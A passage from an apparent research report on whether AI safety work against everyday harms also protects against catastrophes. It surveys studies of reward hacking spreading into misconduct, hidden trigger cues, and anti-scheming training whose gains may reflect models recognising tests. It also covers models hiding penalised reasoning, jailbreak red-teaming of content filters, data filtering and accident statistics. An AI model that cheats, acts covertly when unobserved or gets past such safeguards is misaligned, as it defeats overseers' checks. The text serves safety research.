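Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, using Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and described ways to cheat. They trained it five times under each condition and combined ten measures of misbehavior, including the blackmail and framing tests, into one score, where higher is worse. The runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehavior rose as the cheating began, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Repairing the tasks and inoculation prompting each kept scores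 low.

The replications therefore support the claim that cheating can spread, but they leave the usual size of the effect very uncertain. The case for repairing the tasks depends least on that size, because repairs give programmers working code even if cheating doesn't spread, and also remove a cause of severe misconduct if it does.

### Repairs that pass ordinary tests

Developers can't always fix the training, and more capable models may resist later attempts to change them, so Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model in advance. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests, trained Llama on them, and then ran the same coding tasks.

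Although the documents came before the faulty training, they changed the model's stated opinion of reward hacking without breaking the link between cheating and bad conduct, and may even have strengthened that link. By ordinary checks, the documents worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view under hostile questioning and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the best was slightly worse than the worst run without the documents.

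Jose and Stastny did find that documents could create a link the model lacked. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences reasoned that way more often once it learned to cheat. They also note that their documents were a small amount of text compared with a model's original training data, and that a larger or more carefully written set might work better.

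Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same problem in more common fixes. They started with training data known to cause emergent misalignment, such as answers containing *insecure code* (programs with security holes that the model does not mention). They mixed in good examples, trained on good examples afterward, or changed the context so that the bad answers seemed acceptable. Then they asked the models unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without some feature of the original training. For insecure code, this feature could be as harmless as a request to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

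| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes with poisoned fish, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
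| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Some of these repairs worked better than others. Training on ten thousand good conversations after the insecure code left 0.41% of answers misaligned with the cue present, a large improvement. An untouched GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same conditions, so the repair was incomplete, but a developer would reasonably prefer it to nothing. Dilution did much worse. The model looked almost perfectly safe without the cue, but more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned with it. For the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the cue, so the wording of the questions can't explain the result.

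A tester who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess the cue. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler might have, using an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Most of the trained models gave their name as Hitler almost every time with that prompt, but rarely or never without it. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could trigger this behavior in some of them.

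This complicates the good news about inoculation prompting, though perhaps less than it first appears. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before it answered, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions help. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers, repeating the inoculation prompt led it to give misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own examples and 21.6% if another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much hidden misbehavior Anthropic's version leaves.

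### Training against covert actions

A developer can also train directly against a more serious fault and see how far the improvement spreads. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult a set of rules against *covert actions* before acting. Covert actions include hiding relevant information from a user and secretly doing badly on a test. The researchers compared the models before and after this training on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

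Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The tests were unlike the training, so the models had learned more than a list of forbidden answers. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

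Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise acts covertly 13% of the time, as it did before training. If it recognizes 97% of tests, its measured rate of covert action will be 0.03 × 13%, or about 0.4%. In real use, where there is no test to recognize, it will still act covertly 13% of the time. The actual models are unlikely to be this extreme, since they would have to recognize nearly every test. But the measured rates alone can't distinguish a model whose behavior has improved in real use from one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

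Reading a model's reasoning is one way to detect misbehavior, but Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing visible bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) also found that data can pass safety screening before training and still misalign a model.

### Removing dangerous biology from training data

Several teams have tried to remove dangerous biology from the data before training, because a model that has never learned how to modify a virus can't explain it, however strongly it tends to please users. This method targets catastrophe from the start, so it can't show directly whether work on frequent harms helps prevent catastrophe. It does provide evidence on the reverse question of how much a defense against catastrophe makes a model less useful to ordinary users, and it shows whether one method suits both kinds of harm.

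Filtering training data matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain. Filters that run outside these models are little use because whoever downloads the model can leave them out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage. A less strict version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

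The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics. On a version of the test that did not show them the other possible answers, they did no better than chance. On general knowledge, reading and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. Anthropic got a similar result by filtering out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful capabilities. Both results are encouraging as reverse evidence, because protecting against a catastrophe did little harm to the models' other abilities.

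O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their models the filtered knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. They also compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a surface fix that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

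Filtering did nothing, however, to stop a model from using a dangerous passage in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, so the two methods work better together. But neither method, nor the two combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology, hoping that teaching the models misinformation would work better than leaving them ignorant. In another disappointing result for synthetic documents, this often increased the models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps by making biology more familiar to them.

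AISI researchers and others have since tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some without viral proteins or close relatives of those proteins in the training data. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements by an average of 0.124 for viral proteins, but hardly changed predictions for other proteins. Removing the proteins of one group of viruses also had little effect on the model's performance on other groups, so a filter gives little protection against dangers its designers didn't choose to cover.

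The protection was uneven even within the excluded group. Most of the decline in the ability to predict mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The average decline for the family that includes influenza was only 0.018, so an average over all viruses would overstate the protection for that family.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest model. AISI describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training). Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's 10,000-step attacks would also cost only about $50. The greater obstacle to such an attack is data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, whereas most relevant protein sequences are public.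 So the same fix may slow down someone who wants a chatbot's help with a pathogen but barely delay someone with a protein model.

Filtering also works much less well for everyday harms. O'Brien and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers who removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data. After ordinary safety training, those models were sometimes easier to attack than models that had seen the text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing knowledge than tendencies. A laboratory procedure depends on precise facts found in few documents, but a model needs no rare facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If this hypothesis is right, a company's results from filtering abusive text will be poor evidence of how well filtering dangerous biology would work.

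### Artificial faults and small models

All of these experiments create the fault they study or test a stand-in for the catastrophe. Jose and Stastny used tasks in which honest work failed, and their cheating models ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues used real training tasks, but they chose vulnerable ones and gave the model ways to cheat on them. This is a sensible way to learn whether cheating can spread, but it can't show how often it does so in a normal training run, where a developer may notice and fix some flaws along the way.

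The severe tests also measure things far short of a catastrophe. Framing a fictional trader is alarming, but it requires far less skill than disabling a power grid. Maiwald and colleagues say that their measures track ability with viral proteins rather than ability to cause harm, and that there is no accepted way to convert one into the other.

Model size could change the results in either direction. In the protein models, filtering did more damage to larger models, and that damage was harder to undo, which may favor defenders of larger models. But a more capable model can make better use of a dangerous passage from the internet, and may be better at recognizing tests.

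The largest set of corrections so far used models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten common faults. On the tests the agents were trying to improve scores on, the best methods closed much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score for some faults and less for others: 96% for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. The methods also improved scores on tests the agents had not seen and on somewhat larger models, so the gains did not come only from memorizing answers.

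The agents worked on one fault at a time, which is the right way to find a good treatment for sycophancy but doesn't show how that treatment affects power seeking. Testing every corrected model for the other nine faults would give 90 results, each showing how correcting one fault affects another. Some would probably show improvement and others no change, or even harm. A developer could then spend its training budget on the common faults whose correction also reduces the dangerous ones.

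## Tests of content filters and red-teaming in deployed AI systems

Companies protect a finished product with content filters and account monitoring as well as training. Testers can attack the whole system with both scam requests and pathogen requests. If safeguards transferred freely between the two, both attacks would take about the same effort. Such comparisons are evidence about transfer in both directions, but weaker evidence about whether work on one kind of harm takes resources from work on the other.

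### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, and they count a jailbreak only if the answers it gets are nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. The institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts take to find such a jailbreak.

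Red-teamers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, but the time they need has grown. They got past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, because they could use a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported that his team needed about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests on the same model. The company and testers were also the same, so only the category of request can explain the difference. The strong biological safeguards evidently did little to block other harmful requests.

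Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric." A team may get lucky, and a novice would presumably need much longer than an expert. The hours also measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, which only has to happen once. If the discoverer posts the method online, everyone else can use it within minutes until the company fixes the weakness. But the testers have also improved. Seven hours by a more experienced team may represent a stronger defense than seven hours would have a year earlier, so the 40-fold increase could understate the progress.

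### Why biology is better defended

The institute found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It used data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan, and compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in many categories. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Companies therefore can't count on safeguards improving by themselves as models become more capable.

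The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into building and testing defenses. Some of that effort helps with only one category, such as an extra model that monitors only for biological misuse. The explanation also fits the differences between companies. The institute's team needed about 30 minutes to break some recent models and 5 hours to break others. But the institute does not publish how much effort each company made, so its explanation is the informed opinion of people who have worked with the developers rather than a measured relationship.

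Its other explanation is that some categories have fewer harmless uses. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 requests a day for persuasive emails, 100 of them for scams, and 50 requests a day about making viruses spread more easily, one of them malicious. If the company blocked both topics outright, it would refuse 9,900 harmless requests for emails but only 49 harmless requests about viruses. The company can therefore be much stricter about viruses, even if its filters work equally well on both topics.

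Cybersecurity helps separate the two explanations because it has many harmless uses. In December 2025, the institute found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology. By May 2026, its team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is close to the earlier figures for biology, although the tests may not be equally hard. This result suggests that a company can defend a category with many harmless uses if it tries hard enough.

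Content filters can block harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic says the cybersecurity filters in Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin", meaning that they block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. They block a large fraction of one group of requests that the company considers low-risk, including searches for software weaknesses that other tools can already find. When the filters detect cyber work, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic later reduced mistaken blocks in Fable 5.1, but they were still more common than in Opus 5.

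Strong filters have not ended jailbreaks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Most of its red team's later posts that year are about misbehavior by the models themselves, such as cheating and sabotage, and the monitors meant to catch it.

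Companies differ even more than the institute's hours suggest. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $58 across every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

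All of these domains concern weapons or cyberattacks, so the ranking doesn't compare rare catastrophes with frequent harms. It does show how much the value of one company's work depends on what other companies do. If an attacker can switch to a system that costs $58 to break, as the chikungunya platform switched to a competitor's model, further work on a system that costs $14,000 to break may prevent little harm.

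### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's filters against weapons requests are unusually well documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution," a list of plain-language rules defining harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the rules classify explanations of high-school chemistry as harmless and instructions for purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model writes example questions and answers for each rule. Software then rewords them, translates them and adds known attack techniques, and the researchers train two classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway.

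The researchers first built a prototype content filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break it. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

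A second version, limited to chemical weapons, was much closer to usable. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model with only its ordinary safety training. It refused an additional 0.38% of user traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the inconvenience to chemists. No paid attackers tested this version.

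On a sample of prompts from the bounty program, ordinary safety training reduced the attackers' success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The drop to 14% is some of the most direct evidence on whether routine safety work builds defenses against catastrophe. This training covers dangerous weapons as well as rudeness and fraud, so the routine part alone may contribute even less. The training is still useful against people who ask directly and give up when the model refuses.

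In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system to be stronger and cheaper to run. Their new classifier reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To cut costs, they added a cheaper classifier that first checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, this first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive classifier.

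| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of user traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a linear probe first | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

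An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the older design adds about a quarter to the computation needed to run a model. Based on that figure, the final version adds roughly 1%.

The gain in strength is less certain, because the testers found few vulnerabilities. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final version is probably stronger, but luck could explain the difference. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the bounty program later found some using substantial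 effort and automated tools.

### What the filters owe to ordinary moderation

Filters against abusive content long predate worries about chatbots and pathogens. Sharma and colleagues took the basic idea of a content filter from earlier systems. They acknowledge several, including work by Markov and colleagues in 2023 that also used machine-written examples to train moderation software. They also needed large collections of harmless conversations to teach the classifiers what not to block and to set the thresholds for blocking. A company that already runs and moderates a popular chatbot has much of what they needed.

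The researchers had to build the rest specifically for weapons. They worked with specialists to define which information is dangerous, trained the classifiers on elaborate attacks, and needed a way to grade whether an answer gave enough detail to matter. They had also tried the more familiar method of retraining the model on successful attacks, but in early experiments this did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

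The method transfers more readily than any particular filter. The team switched from one group of weapons to another by writing a new constitution and training again, without collecting examples by hand. The same could be done for scams, although a company would have to tell a fraudulent invoice from a genuine one, which may be harder than recognizing instructions for nerve gas. Anthropic paid for this research because of its commitments on catastrophic misuse. Any benefit to scam filters would therefore be evidence that work on rare catastrophes helps against frequent harms, which is the reverse of the effect this report examines.

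Linear probes could make that benefit substantial. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Once a company has built one probe, adding others for fraud or harassment takes almost no extra computation, though the company would still have to gather training examples and handle complaints about wrongful blocks.

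For now, the distinction between what one filter covers and what another covers can be quite fine. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber filters should always block phishing that delivers malicious software. Fraud that relies only on deceiving people is outside their scope, though the company says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. The cyber filters therefore cover a fake bank message that installs a virus, but not one that only asks for the victim's savings. This separation allows each filter to have its own threshold, but it also makes the strength of one filter a poor guide to the strength of another.

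### What threat reports can show

Several AI companies publish threat reports on misuse they have detected. These reports could show whether monitoring for everyday abuse also catches severe misuse, if they identify which safeguard first detected each case. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report does this for the chikungunya case. A specialized safeguard, the biological filter, first flagged the activity, and a general method, tracing linked accounts, revealed the wider platform.

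A case that began with a common harm would be better evidence that routine monitoring builds defenses against catastrophe. For example, an investigator looking into spam accounts might discover that one of them was also asking about toxins. Companies can make such connections. OpenAI combines refusals and filters with later detection of suspicious activity, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously. If a history of fraud counts toward that assessment, anti-fraud work makes the biological safeguards somewhat stricter for people who have already broken the rules. It would do nothing about a careful attacker who opens a new account and never sends spam.

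Even a long list of cases wouldn't settle the main question, because threat reports include only misuse that the company found and chose to describe. A company that caught five dangerous users and missed none could publish the same report as one that caught five and missed fifty. Readers also can't tell how much the company's ordinary abuse staff contributed unless the company explains how each investigation began.

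A controlled test would avoid this problem. The company could switch off its biological filter while trusted testers imitated severe misuse from ordinary accounts, then count how many testers its everyday monitoring caught. OpenAI already cooperates with the UK AI Security Institute in the ways this would require. It has given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed, and has selectively disabled safeguards so that testers could examine the remaining ones. But the results would depend heavily on how the testers behaved. The institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

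### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers send a system 10,000 randomly chosen requests and it handles all of them safely. If each request has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. More generally, after *n* random tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

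A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures for a product used a billion times. Its developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

The same 10,000 tests would be adequate for a frequent harm. If the system gave bad advice 1% of the time, the testers would see about 100 failures and could estimate the true rate at roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. They could also tell whether next month's version was better. A company that uses one test set for everything will therefore have precise figures on frequent harms but almost no information about rare ones. Even if nobody is careless, a manager who sees zero failures for a rare harm may be falsely reassured.

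Red-teaming doesn't fit the rule neatly, because skilled attackers don't choose requests at random. A clean record against 10,000 determined attacks is more impressive than one against 10,000 ordinary messages. But the rule's guarantee covers only requests drawn from the same source as the tests, so an attacker with a technique no tester thought of might succeed every time.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

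A company can learn more from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing. A chatbot's answers vary, so a request that it refuses in one test might succeed once in ten thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance of success the request's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to predict the highest in a much larger one.

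They convert the probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as *p* does. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample, relating each score to how rare requests with at least that score are. Extending the line gives a forecast for requests too rare to appear in the sample. The straight line follows from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in many kinds of data behave as the amount of data grows.

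Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests. The worst one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst one in a thousand reaches 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Making the requests ten times rarer has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, which is a reduction of a third. The method assumes that each further factor of ten will do the same:

| Size of deployment | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
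|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 requests | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 requests | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 requests | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Trying each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly reveal no failures. But the company would learn from the forecast that 100,000 requests probably include one that works about once in 60 attempts, which a patient attacker could easily make.

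Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind of error. The method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method's were too low 72% of the time. The rule of three would allow errors far wider than a factor of ten, and it can't distinguish a system that narrowly avoided failure from one that was never close.

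Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little computation to calculate, but real answers can be harmful in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the researchers looked for key words anywhere in the answer, and their predictions of when the worst request would succeed more often than not were correct 75% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors, though such questions may not reflect how a model acts on real tasks.

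The method should fail when future requests differ from the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't learn from their failures, but real attackers keep changing their approach. People may also start using a model for new purposes once they discover what it can do. The largest test sets were about a thousand times the size of the samples, so a forecast for billions of requests would extrapolate well beyond anything the researchers have checked.

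The forecasts also apply only to the category of request tested. A company could use 1,000 requests for scam messages to predict the worst of a million such requests, but not to predict failures on requests about pathogens. The method is valuable because it extracts information about rare failures from ordinary-sized tests, but the company still has to run separate tests for each danger.

### Red-teaming and the charge of security theater

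Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations. It recommends starting from the damage a product could do and working backward to the attacks that might cause it. For example, a model used to summarize patient records deserves more attention than the same model used for creative writing, and a small model that knows little about weapons may not need a weapons test.

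They also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, because the model is usually one part of a larger product with other weaknesses. In one operation, they combined a language model with ordinary speech software to build an automated telephone scammer. In another, a model's safety training blocked harmful requests much better in one kind of input than in another, so a safeguard may fail when the same request arrives in a different form.

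The team began with traditional security flaws and has increasingly tested for harms such as hate speech and content about self-harm. The same staff therefore serve several purposes, which illustrates how *g*, the interaction between tasks, can be positive or negative. Because the number of products grew faster than people could test by hand, the team wrote PyRIT, a program that automates part of the work and can be used for many kinds of harm. But Bullwinkel and colleagues consider human judgment essential, so automation is unlikely to end the competition for specialists' time.

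Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) were more skeptical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six public exercises involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepMind and others, and found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it or what a company should disclose afterward. In half of the cases, the organizers had published no specific examples of the harmful behavior they found. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming could be useful, but warned that presenting it as an answer to every concern about AI "verges on security theater," meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much.

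They also observed that crowdworkers with limited time often returned to the same kinds of harm because those were easy to produce, so more complicated risks may have gone completely untested. This bears directly on crowding out, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same pattern when an employer rewards what it can count. Experts with more time and freedom chose different risks and explored them in more depth. The evidence comes from only a few exercises, and companies may have done better work in private, but it suggests that adding general testers won't necessarily lead to more testing for catastrophe. A company would do better to assign some testers a specific severe risk and give them enough time to pursue it.

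Since then, companies have addressed part of the criticism. The tests of Constitutional Classifiers had a fixed set of questions, a definition of success and published counts of failures and hours. Outside testers now get far more access, and FAR.AI compares companies under identical conditions. OpenAI also publishes how well its models resist jailbreaks before any filter is added. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters therefore probably explain much of FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Sol, although the two sets of tests differ.

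Experts still disagree about what counts as a failure. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle.

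Under the draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0 however many people use it, and the assessment stops there. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a company could discard an early warning, because a jailbreak that produces only trivial results from today's model might produce dangerous ones from its successor. Recording the jailbreak and retrying it on each new model would take little effort.

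Most of these improvements concern weapons and cyberattacks. Testing for everyday harms is less standardized, partly because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, those harms are "pervasive but difficult to measure." This is the reverse of the multitask model, in which frequent harms were easier to count than rare ones. A company can easily count blocked scams, but it is harder to judge how many answers harmed lonely or distressed users. By contrast, the results of a bounty for answers to eight questions about weapons can be scored exactly.

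### What a gap between categories can mean

The gap between five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms is strong evidence against automatic transfer, but it could have arisen in several ways. The company may have moved engineers from scam filters to biological ones, so that preparation for catastrophe crowded out routine work. It may have hired new people for biology and left the scam team as it was. Or it may have worked equally hard on both and succeeded only where there were few harmless uses to protect.

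None of these histories involves routine work weakening defenses against catastrophe. A well-defended biological category doesn't rule out such weakening, because the jailbreak might have taken ten hours if the engineers who maintain the company's spam filters had worked on biology instead. It might also have taken only one hour if the company had never learned to run filters on a popular product.

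Repeated tests would help distinguish these possibilities. The institute could report expert hours for the same categories on each new model, and companies could disclose how many people worked on each safeguard. If a company's biological safeguards stopped improving after it doubled its fraud team, while its competitors' safeguards kept improving, that would suggest crowding out. Faster improvement in the biological safeguards after the fraud team built new tools would suggest that routine work was helping.

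## Whether minor incidents predict disasters, and what AI incident reports collect

Tests of safeguards cover only the attacks that testers try, so AI companies also need to learn from what goes wrong in ordinary use. Mining, aviation and oil companies have kept accident records for decades, and researchers have used them to check whether frequent small accidents make a disaster more likely. Like the main question of this report, most of this evidence concerns how frequent small harms relate to rare large ones. But the disasters studied are much smaller than an AI catastrophe would be, and many killed a single worker.

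### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which still influences how companies manage safety. After analyzing about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that injured nobody. He drew these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

Safety managers have taken two claims from the accident triangle: that small and large accidents occur in a stable ratio, and that they have the same causes. Whether routine safety work also builds defenses against disaster depends more on the second claim. Suppose a mine has 300 near misses, 29 minor injuries and one death. If weak roof supports cause most of the events of each kind, better supports will reduce all three numbers. But if most of the minor injuries are cut hands, gloves might reduce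 their number from 29 to 10, which would change the ratio without making another death less likely.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original data are no longer available. A later study of British railways found that minor and severe events had similar causes, but other researchers found distinct ones. The safety specialist Fred Manuele argued that many fatal accidents happen without any smaller accidents to warn of them.

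### Small accidents and deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines must report deaths and injuries to the federal government, along with certain near misses, such as an unplanned roof fall or a failed hoist that injures nobody. They counted each mine's injuries and near misses in one year and checked whether anyone died there the next year. They found 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year.

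*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines between 2006 and 2017, so the two samples overlap. Both studies report odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event in one year is associated with 10% higher odds of a death in the next. Because deaths are rare, the odds are almost the same as the probability.

| Event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no adjustment | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours worked and the other events | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours worked |
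|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | Not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The adjustments matter because larger mines have more incidents of every kind. A mine with a thousand workers will have more sprained wrists and more deaths than a mine with ten, even if both are equally careful. After adjusting for hours worked and the other kinds of event, most of the apparent effect of disabling injuries disappears, and near misses have a small effect.

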